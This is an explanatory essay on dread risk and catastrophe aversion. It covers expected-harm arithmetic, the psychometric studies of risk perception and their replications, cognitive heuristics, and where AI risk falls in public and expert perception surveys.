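# Dread risk and the priority given to rare catastrophes over chronic harms

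## Rare catastrophes, chronic harms and how they are compared

Some hazards kill people one or two at a time, in numbers that hardly change from year to year, while others kill no one for decades and then kill hundreds or thousands in a day. Governments, insurers and engineers have to divide money and attention between the two kinds. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied how people make that division and how they ought to make it. Much of their work is about whether a hazard that strikes rarely but massively should get more attention than one that does equal harm over the long run.

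Everyday reactions suggest that many people see deaths in a single disaster as worse than a larger number of scattered deaths. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in a single year. Austria held two days of national mourning for the train passengers, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Few people would use that word for the road deaths. *Economics of catastrophes* gives a similar American example. A USAir crash near Pittsburgh in 1994 killed about 130 people and was considered a catastrophe, while the roughly one thousand deaths in car crashes that week were not. On that account, people don't mentally connect scattered deaths, so they don't see them as a single loss.

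Both comparisons are between a smaller toll and a larger one. To find out whether the concentration of harm alone deserves extra weight, one has to hold the totals equal, which requires some definitions.

### Chronic harm, catastrophic harm and expected harm

Chronic harm occurs continually, in many small, separate events. Road deaths are the usual example. Catastrophic harm is very large harm from one event or connected chain of events, such as an earthquake and the fires that follow it. *Tipping points ahead?*, a psychological study of responses to climate predictions, uses a similar distinction. It asks survey respondents to place climate change on a seven-point scale between a risk that takes lives "only one at a time" and one that takes "many lives at once". In disaster planning, PreventionWeb's *Intensive and extensive risk* uses "intensive" for severe events of medium to low frequency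 and "extensive" for smaller, more frequent ones.

Whether a loss counts as very large depends on who bears it. A child's death is a catastrophe for the parents but not usually for the country. Kaprun was a catastrophe for Austria, or at least for the state of Salzburg. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, was a catastrophe for the world.

Whether a harm is catastrophic or chronic also depends on what counts as a single event. Stefánsson imagines a government that raises the speed limit and so causes 155 extra road deaths over four months. Under the definitions above, these deaths are chronic harm because they occur in scattered crashes, though they might well look like a catastrophe if seen as the outcome of one decision. The jurist Richard Posner, whom Stefánsson quotes, includes suddenness in his definition: a catastrophe does harm "so great and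 sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events". The decision analyst Ralph Keeney ranked risks by how catastrophic they are instead of drawing a line between catastrophes and other harms. On his approach, a one in a million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, because the average number of deaths is the same but the possible loss is larger.

The average in that comparison is expected harm, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability:

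expected harm = (probability of loss 1 × size of loss 1) + (probability of loss 2 × size of loss 2) + …

Analysts often measure expected harm in deaths, but they can also use injuries, money or hectares of forest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people have calculated expected harm since the 17th century, but the practice of calling it "the risk" dates from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants. This is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. An analyst who considers only expected harm gives equal attention to any two hazards with the same figure, even if the harm occurs in very different ways.

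### Two hazards with the same average

Suppose a country of three million people faces two hazards. Hazard A kills 30 people every year, in 30 separate accidents. Hazard B has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 3,000 people at once, and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected harm of 30 deaths a year, since 3,000 × 0.01 = 30.

If both hazards kill residents at random, each gives a resident a 1 in 100,000 chance of death every year, so no resident has a personal reason to fear one more than the other. *Resource allocation, equity and public risk* examines this extreme case, in which the yearly chance of death and the expected total are both equal. The hazards differ only in their effect on the country as a whole. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe this as a difference in spread, meaning that B's possible death tolls lie much further from the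 average than A's.

That spread has an awkward consequence for anyone who tries to learn about B from experience. Assume that B's chance of striking is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance that it does not strike in a given year is 0.99, so the chance that it does not strike in 30 years is 0.99 to the power 30, or about 74%. The full range of 30-year records looks like this:

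| Disasters in 30 years | Chance of such a record | Deaths on record | Average deaths per year on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 22% | 3,000 | 100 |
| Two or more | 4% | 6,000 or more | 200 or more |

Most of the time, then, the record is blank, and a planner who went by past deaths would conclude that B is harmless. Any other record overstates the danger, because even one disaster in 30 years works out at 100 deaths a year, more than three times the true average. No 30-year record of B can show the true average of 30 deaths a year, because that would require a total of 900 deaths and B kills 3,000 people at a time.

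Hazard A's record over the same period, by contrast, contains 900 deaths. Even if the annual toll varied randomly around 30, a planner could use those deaths to estimate the average to within about two a year. Waiting longer helps with B, but slowly. After a century there is still a 37% chance of having seen no disaster, and reaching a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 300 years, which is longer than most technologies stay the same.

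Drug regulators face this problem because a rare side effect may never turn up in a clinical trial. They use what *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of 3. If none of *n* patients suffers the side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This is the rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*. For 30 years without an event from hazard B, the rule gives 3/30, or about 10% a year. At that rate B would kill 300 people a year on average, ten times as many as A. So 30 years without an event is compatible with a hazard that does no harm and with one ten times worse than A. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise cautions that detecting zero events does not show that a treatment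 is free of the suspected harm, and that one should ask how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how hard they looked.

Analysts therefore have to estimate a figure for B from something other than B's own death toll. If 50 other countries have the same hazard, 30 years of their combined records provide 1,500 years of experience and about 15 disasters. Insurers work in roughly this way. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that past losses are a good guide when the future looks like the past, or when past events are similar enough to form a data set.

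Without such data, engineers can break a disaster down into steps and estimate the chance of each. Multiplying those chances can understate the risk when failures share a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail together, but the real chance may be far higher, because one fire could destroy all three and so could one mistake repeated during maintenance.

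### Three reasons for giving the rare hazard more weight

Someone who has followed the arithmetic may still want to spend more on B than on A, for any of three different reasons.

One is an error about B's probability or size. A planner who believes without evidence that B strikes once in 20 years will put its expected harm at 150 deaths a year and give it five times the attention that A gets. The priority follows from the belief, but the belief is false. People may also err in the other direction and treat B's probability as zero after 30 years without B. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues for special precautions partly on the ground that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Better information is the remedy for both errors.

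The planner may instead be making a value judgment about large losses, accepting the figures of 1 in 100 and 3,000 but still thinking it worse to lose 3,000 people at once than one at a time over a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger example by comparing a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty will. The second risk has half the expected harm, yet a cautious person may prefer the first. Economists call this attitude catastrophe aversion when the two risks have the same expected number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich also define its opposite, catastrophe acceptance.

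Some of what looks like a preference of this sort may really concern harm that a death count leaves out. Stefánsson describes a remote village with two doctors and no prospect of attracting more. In one scenario exactly one doctor dies, and in the other there is an even chance that both die or that neither does. Expected deaths are the same, but if both doctors die the village also loses its medical care, so the expected harms are unequal. Only a preference that remains after such harms are counted is purely about how concentrated the deaths are. Suppose that a government can cut B's average toll by 20 deaths a year or, for the same money, cut A's by 25. If it chooses B, it accepts five more expected deaths a year to make a mass loss less likely. People can argue about whether that is right, but statistics cannot show that the choice rests on a factual mistake.

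The remaining reason is an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose the engineers who study B are not confident in the figure of 1 in 100, and think the true annual chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The average of the three is 3.7 in 100, which raises B's expected harm from 30 deaths a year to 111, even though the middle estimate is unchanged and the calculation gives no extra weight to large losses. The average rises because a chance ten times higher adds 270 deaths a year, while one ten times lower removes only 27. Not all uncertainty has this effect, since a range running evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 in 100 would leave the average at 1 in 100. A's long record leaves much less room for such an adjustment.

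Sometimes people can list the possible outcomes of a decision but cannot defend even a range of probabilities for them. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) discusses such cases in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. One response is the maximin rule, under which a planner picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Sunstein finds the rule sensible when the worst outcome is grave and there is little to gain by risking it. The rule is much harder to defend if removing the worst case would cost a great deal, give up large benefits or create new uncertain risks. An allowance for uncertainty can therefore be too large. It can also rest on a threat that is not credible, and it should shrink as evidence comes in.

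From here on, "bias" means only an error about probability or size. Many writers use the word more broadly. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, note that a stronger reaction to rare events that kill many people at once is "often considered a bias" when a steadier hazard kills as many, and *Economics of catastrophes* describes concentrated losses as "overcounted". The broad usage prejudges the question by treating a value judgment or a prudent margin as a mistake. The narrow usage follows decision theory in distinguishing pessimism, a fault in a person's beliefs about what will happen, from cautiousness, a feature of the person's choices. Its drawback is that spending alone does not reveal a bias. Two governments may each spend twice as much on B as on A, one because its ministers have the probability wrong and the other because its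 ministers have it right and dread a mass loss. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what the ministers believe about B and why.

The question arises for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers have concentrated their safety policies on catastrophic outcomes. Since 2023 several companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test their most advanced models for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that "focuses on possible severe risks". Carpenter and colleagues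 point out that insurers normally work from a record of past losses, which AI catastrophes lack. Developers therefore cannot justify their focus by counting past deaths.

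## What dread risk is and how psychologists measure it

Researchers have to ask people what they think to tell a mistaken belief about a hazard from a considered aversion to mass death. A group of psychologists in Oregon began to do this systematically in the 1970s. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the group was reacting to Chauncey Starr's 1969 attempt to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" from statistics alone. Starr assumed that society had already found, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. On that assumption, he calculated that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefits. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted the assumption,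 and in 1978 they published a study in which people gave their views of 30 activities and technologies.

In the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on numerical scales, and researchers look for the factors behind the ratings. They have found two, called dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. Unknown risk is high for hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

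### The nine scales

The participants in 1978 were 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, including some members' husbands. Their list of hazards included vaccinations, bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, explains how such participants judged overall risk. They ranked the items, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky.

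Participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with a new American sample and wording close to the original. The table lists the nine scales and the average scores the new sample gave nuclear power and motor vehicles.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
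| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| Immediacy of death or injury | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Scientific knowledge | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Control through skill or diligence | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| Chronic or catastrophic | chronic | catastrophic | 5.97 | 4.10 |
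| Common or dread | common | dread | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Severity of consequences | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 |

The chronic–catastrophic scale most closely matches the difference between Hazards A and B in the earlier example. Participants judged whether each item was "a risk that kills people one at a time" or "a risk that kills large numbers of people at once". On a separate scale, common–dread, they judged whether people have learned to live with a risk and can think about it fairly calmly, or dread it at the level of a gut reaction.

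An activity can score high on one of these scales and low on the other. Surgery averaged 4.58 for dread but only 2.28 for catastrophe, which makes sense because operations kill patients one at a time. Railways showed the opposite pattern, averaging 5.08 for catastrophe and 2.47 for dread. Motor vehicles averaged 4.10 on the chronic–catastrophic scale, just on the catastrophic side of the midpoint, although road deaths are a chronic harm. Some participants may have been thinking of the large number of deaths each year, in which case their answers did not measure quite what the scale's wording suggests.

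### From nine scales to two factors

The researchers then average the ratings for each hazard on each scale. If 75 people rate nuclear power for dread, their 75 scores become one number. The result is a table of 30 hazards by nine averages. Averaging reduces the effect of careless answers and of differences in how people use a scale, since some people avoid extreme numbers and others don't. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that averaging gives a more stable picture of how technologies differ but loses information about differences between people.

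Many of the nine columns in this grid overlap. A correlation measures how much, and is 1 if two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, dread correlated at 0.68 with catastrophic potential and at 0.75 with the likelihood of death. Hazards whose risks were unfamiliar to the people exposed also tended to be unfamiliar to scientists, and these two ratings correlated at 0.85.

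Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with fewer composite scores, called factors, that keep as much information as possible about how the hazards differ. A teacher with pupils' marks in algebra, geometry, spelling and grammar might find that two composites, one for mathematics and one for language, contain nearly all the information in the four marks. Factor analysis can likewise reduce a hazard's nine average ratings to two scores, one for dread and one for unknown risk.

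Each scale has a loading on each factor, which works like a correlation between the two. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation between hazards on that scale that the factor explains. In the 2013 survey that Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed, the common–dread scale had a loading of 0.90 on the dread factor and −0.20 on the unknown factor, so the factors explained 81% and 4% of the variation, or 85% together. Across all nine scales, the two factors explained 84%, and a third would have added only 6%.

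The scales that make up each factor have changed over time. In 1978 the likelihood of death had the highest loading on what is now the dread factor, at 0.91, and the original researchers called the factor "severity". Catastrophic potential had loadings of 0.55 on that factor and 0.62 on the other, unknown risk, so it did not belong clearly to either. Lack of control loaded almost entirely on unknown risk. By 2013 both scales loaded heavily on the dread factor, catastrophic potential at 0.85 and lack of control at 0.88. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both samples were too small for a precise comparison, but note that their version resembles the one in Slovic's studies of the 1980s.

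The results of factor analysis also depend on which questions researchers ask. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey by Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell in which people answered open-ended questions about industrial hazards. The respondents showed no spontaneous concern for future generations, although people do express it when a questionnaire includes a scale for it. Researchers also name the factors themselves. A high score on the factor they call "dread" means that people gave a hazard a certain combination of ratings, whether or not they strongly fear it.

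### Why lay people and experts disagreed about nuclear power

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science*, places 81 hazards on a map with dread along one axis and unknown risk along the other. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology, then a new field, are high on both. People dreaded nerve gas accidents and the failure of large dams but considered them well understood. Microwave ovens and water chlorination seemed unfamiliar but caused little dread, while bicycles and power mowers are low on both.

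Slovic and colleagues found that a hazard's position on the map predicted lay people's attitudes well and that the dread factor mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgments were much less closely related to the map.

Laypeople and experts differed sharply over nuclear power. League of Women Voters members and a group of students both ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked it eighth. Experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first, which the League members ranked second.

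*Rating the Risks* compares these judgments with technical estimates of annual deaths, which were available for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that experts used "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates. When asked to estimate annual deaths, lay people gave figures broadly similar to the technical ones, so ignorance of death rates was not the main reason for the difference. Their risk ratings differed even from their own estimates of deaths.

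The researchers also asked how many people each hazard would kill in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about one in two million per year for 100 reactors. That figure excludes later deaths from cancer, which respondents may have counted. Even so, the gap suggests that part of the disagreement was about how bad an accident could be. If the lay estimates were too high, that part was a bias in the narrow sense of misjudging the number of deaths.

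Another part of the disagreement concerned what "risk" should include. The researchers could predict the risk judgments of League members and students almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Someone who counts dread and lethality as part of risk can rank nuclear power first without getting any fact wrong, so the ranking alone does not show that the League members were mistaken.

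It also does not show that they objected to the concentration of deaths as such. Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk correlated at 0.71 with the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal and 0.68 with dread, but only 0.30 with catastrophic potential. The hazards also differ in death tolls, benefits and much else, unlike the options in experiments where people choose between one large accident and many small ones.

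### What happened when researchers repeated the study

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people online in August 2013 and excluded eight who had not followed the instructions. Of the remaining 75, 33 rated the hazards' risks and 42 rated their benefits, and then everyone completed the nine scales. The new risk ranking correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, so the order had changed little in 35 years. Handguns ranked first, with an average risk score of 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Motor vehicles scored 50.

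Over time, people became more confident that they understood nuclear power. In 1978 it was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth on unknown risk, while remaining far above motor vehicles on dread. People gave higher risk ratings to hazards that scored higher on dread, but lower ratings to those that scored higher on unknown risk. Food colouring, for instance, seemed poorly understood but not very dangerous. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not seem to make people rate a hazard as risky.

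One result does not fit well with the idea that dread drives demands for safety. Participants said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be. Those who thought it too high said how many times safer the item would have to become. On average, participants who had earlier rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, and those who had rated benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. For nuclear power, which people dreaded far more, the figures were only 2.5 and 2.7.

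In 1978, a hazard's perceived risk correlated with how much people wanted that risk reduced, at 0.75 among participants who had rated benefits and 0.66 among those who had rated risks. By 2013 these correlations had dropped to 0.25 and 0.19, too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of 30 hazards. Participants may have thought that nuclear power was already under strict control, or they may have had the number of road deaths in mind. The measure also looks erratic, since participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer and handguns only 1.1 times safer, though they considered skiing far less risky. The result is too unreliable to prove that people put road safety first, but it does mean that a high dread rating is weak evidence that the public wants a government to put that hazard first.

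Small samples have been a general problem. In 2022 the review platform Peer Community in Registered Reports assessed a plan to repeat the 1978 study. In the reviews, published in Chambers's *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (2022), Toby Wise commented that nobody had yet made a well-powered or preregistered attempt to repeat it. Wise added that recruiting more people would not entirely solve the problem, because averaging the ratings turns each hazard into a single data point. A study with 14 hazards therefore has only 14 points, however many people take part.

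Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked a larger sample of 382 people about 24 activities and technologies, nine of which reflected newer concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. Even with the new items, the dread and unknown factors appeared again in the averaged ratings, but there was only modest support for them in the individual ratings.

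*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) also tests the paradigm, by analysing American opinion on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Because each hazard is analysed separately, any pattern has to come from differences among respondents rather than differences between hazards. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, dread and fatality formed a dread factor, and the two knowledge scales formed an unknown factor. In two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Lack of control had also moved from one factor to the other between 1978 and 2013, which makes it the least settled part of the usual definition of dread risk. Catastrophic impact, fatality and dread have grouped together more consistently.

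### Does averaging exaggerate the result?

The weak results for individuals support an old criticism of the psychometric model. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, wrote that the model explains only around 20% of the variance in people's individual answers before they are averaged. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* gives a similar figure and calls the claim that the model explains more a "statistical illusion" caused by analysing averages.

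The same opinions can give very different correlations depending on whether the researcher averages them before or after looking for a pattern. Suppose that dread and perceived risk are perfectly correlated across hazards, except for random noise in people's answers. Suppose also that the true differences between hazards have a variance of 1 on both scales, and that the noise has a variance of 1.25 and is independent for each answer. The correlation between individual ratings of dread and risk is then 1/(1 + 1.25), or about 0.44, and its square is about 20%. Averaging over 30 people divides the variance of the noise by 30, to about 0.04. The correlation rises to 1/1.04, or 0.96, and its square to about 92%.

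Slovic and colleagues had themselves examined whether dread explains differences between individuals, using ratings from 95 lay people. Across hazards, average dread correlated 0.68 with average perceived risk. When they took each hazard separately and compared individuals' ratings of dread and risk, the average correlation was only 0.19, with 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles. They described this as "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals and explained why such correlations tend to be low. People may answer carelessly, use the scales differently, or disagree too little to analyse. If everybody dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people consider it riskier than others do.

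This second analysis drops the averages used in the first and compares people instead of hazards. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) tested the two changes separately in Santiago, Chile, and found that each reduced the share of variation that the factors explained by a similar amount. Sjöberg was therefore right that averaging inflates the figures, but the lowest results for individuals, which critics cite, are low partly because they come from comparing people instead of hazards. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also reports that the usual factors explain more about individual participants than earlier researchers had supposed.

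The relevant figure depends on what one wants to explain. Averages help show why a whole population reacts more strongly to nuclear power than to cars, which a government facing public pressure has reason to care about. They explain little about why one voter fears nuclear power and a neighbour does not. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averaging probably makes people's judgments look more consistent than they are.

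Some of Sjöberg's other objections do not depend on averaging. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) argues that researchers have measured dread badly and that it has little explanatory power when measured properly. The wording of the common–dread scale gives the first claim some support, since participants report whether "people" dread a hazard and might answer yes without dreading it themselves. Sjöberg also disputes the contrast between emotional lay people and objective experts. He argues that experts perceive most risks much as the public does but give drastically lower ratings to risks they are responsible for managing.

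### Where AI falls on the scales

AI seems likely to fall in the high-dread, high-unknown corner of the map. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which examines attitudes to AI and driving safety, describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived control, and traffic hazards as familiar. The study drew this starting assumption from the theory and did not measure it.

Direct measurements of how people perceive AI on these scales are recent. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) measured AI alongside other digital hazards on the dread and unknown scales. This allows a comparison with other online threats but not with reactors or cars. The Basel Risk Norms, a data set described in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024), allow a wider comparison because they contain ratings of 1,004 sources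 of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination, on nine psychometric scales.

Most surveys of opinion about AI do not measure dread. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how 120 AI experts and 400 American voters judged the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, the two quantities used to calculate expected harm. A person can rate an outcome as likely and severe without finding it uncontrollable or dreadful, so researchers cannot use these ratings to place AI on the dread factor.

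The gap between experts and the public seems to recur. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person judged 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as create many jobs or come to consider humans a threat. On a scale from −100 to +100, perceived risk averaged 34.7 among the public and 19.3 among the experts. The public also considered AI more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did.

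The public also gave risk more weight relative to benefit than the experts did when judging AI overall. Perceived benefit had about twice as much influence as perceived risk on whether the public saw a development as positive, and about three times as much among the experts.

There is too little evidence to say that the experts are again closer to the facts, as in the dispute over nuclear power. In the 1970s researchers could compare both groups' ratings with estimates of annual deaths, but nobody has a comparable series for most of the 71 developments, many of which had not happened. If Sjöberg is right that experts give low ratings to risks they manage themselves, interpreting the views of people who build AI systems requires particular care.

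AI experts also disagree about which dangers come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports which three of 24 areas of AI risk most concerned each of 272 experts for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Power centralisation followed with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th for severity. The study gives two possible explanations. Experts rated severity only within their own fields but chose their concerns from the full list, so risks outside their fields may have been especially salient. The experts may also have considered something that the severity scale missed.

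A single score for "AI" would combine very different things. When earlier researchers split nuclear power into waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents, they found the same two factors, but each part had its own position on the map. The German survey also found differences between uses of AI. Experts' assessments were similar to the public's for AI that makes medical diagnoses and for criminals' use of AI, but the two groups disagreed about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

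## Why people overweight some catastrophes and ignore others

People do not always act as if they dread the hazards they call dreadful in surveys. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, noted that some people fought natural gas terminals that experts called safe, while people living below large dams generally took little notice of experts' warnings. Yet large dam failure is one of the more dreaded hazards on Slovic's map. Psychologists have proposed several processes that might explain such differences. Some draw attention to catastrophes, others draw it away, and a few do either, depending on recent events.

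### Vivid memories and strong feelings

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. This often works, because common events are usually easier to recall, but a recent disaster or a vivid film can make a rare event seem common. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated annual deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Uncertain guesses that stayed too close to 50,000 would produce some of this pattern, so the errors about particular causes are better evidence for availability. Participants thought that accidents killed as many people as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many. They also thought that pregnancy, birth and abortion together killed about as many people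 as diabetes, which killed about 80 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as fires, homicides and natural disasters, and to underestimate causes such as stroke and emphysema, which kill one person at a time and are common in nonfatal form.

These errors are biases in the narrow sense because they are about the number of deaths. People were also too confident in them. When asked which of two causes of death was more frequent, participants gave odds of 100 to 1 or higher about a quarter of the time, and about one in eight of those answers was wrong.

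Availability can also lead people to overlook a danger. The same researchers showed some people a diagram of everything that might stop a car from starting, and others a version with half the causes removed. Both groups judged their diagram about equally complete. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were about as insensitive to the missing causes. Engineers who estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster by listing the ways it could happen risk the same mistake, because nothing in the list shows which causes they failed to think of.

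The affect heuristic is the use of a general feeling about something to judge both its risks and its benefits. People who dislike nuclear power, for instance, may judge it both more dangerous and less useful. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology and seeing whether their opinion of the other changed. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales before and after reading the information.

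| Participants read that | Predicted effect | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit seems lower | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit seems higher | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk seems lower | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk seems higher | −0.14 |

The first three results match the prediction. In the fourth case, participants accepted that the benefits were low, but their ratings of risk hardly changed. The effect on judgments has therefore mostly been replicated, but the explanation is less certain. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that feelings caused the changes, and they mention more recent research in which ease of recall affected risk judgments more than feelings did. If the explanation is right, fear of a technology would make it seem both more dangerous and less worth having, while liking a hazard, such as driving, would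 make it seem safer and more worth having.

Sunstein calls a related tendency "probability neglect." When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. If engineers made Hazard B ten times less likely, its expected harm would fall from 30 deaths a year to three, but someone who neglected probability would remain almost as afraid as before. That person may know both figures but not use them, in which case a survey of their beliefs would show no error.

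The best-known experiment on this subject failed to replicate in a much larger study. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. The low probability seemed to matter less for the more exciting prize. Klein and colleagues put the same choice to 7,218 people in the replication project *Many Labs 2* and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely.

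This failure does not settle how people respond to frightening prospects, because a kiss is a pleasant one. Experiments with real unpleasant outcomes have given mixed results. In *Money does not stink*, participants were less sensitive to probability when gambling with foul smells than with the sums of money they would have paid to avoid them. But in *A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007), participants offered lotteries with real electric shocks weighted probabilities much as people had in earlier studies. This evidence does not justify assuming that the public ignores the probability of a nuclear accident.

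### How alarm spreads

Most people learn about an accident from others, so memory and feeling can explain only part of a public reaction. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how information about a hazard passes through scientists, government agencies, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a changed version. The researchers call this process social amplification, although it can also weaken a message. People then act on what they have heard, perhaps by protesting or demanding new rules, and these actions have further consequences.

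Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and reduced operation of reactors around the world, although they thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. They argue that such a reaction is not simply a mistake, because a technical estimate that counts only deaths and damage leaves out wider costs, and a strong public response can help to correct that omission. This argument is partly circular, since the alarm itself produced many of those costs. It is more convincing when an accident gives people good reason to think that a worse one is likely.

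Kasperson and colleagues called their account a framework rather than a full theory. It plausibly describes what happened after Three Mile Island, but it cannot be used to predict which accident will cause the next alarm.

### Why fear stops rising with the death toll

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, found in a series of nine experiments that people consider a disaster that kills 100 people about as frightening as one that kills 1,000. In the first, 83 students in Granada imagined that an unknown disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated their fear from 0 to 10. Fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but practically the same for 1,000 as for 100. The same pattern appeared with poisonous fumes and earthquakes. People did distinguish between 100 and 1,000 when thinking about money, and expected to be more upset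 at losing 1,000 euros than 100.

One explanation is that fear peaks when a risk could kill about as many people as belong to a typical social circle of family, friends and regular contacts. Early humans who lost their whole group could have died as a result, while further deaths among strangers would have made little difference to their survival. In one experiment, fear peaked at a median of 100 deaths, and the median participant had a social circle of 77 people.

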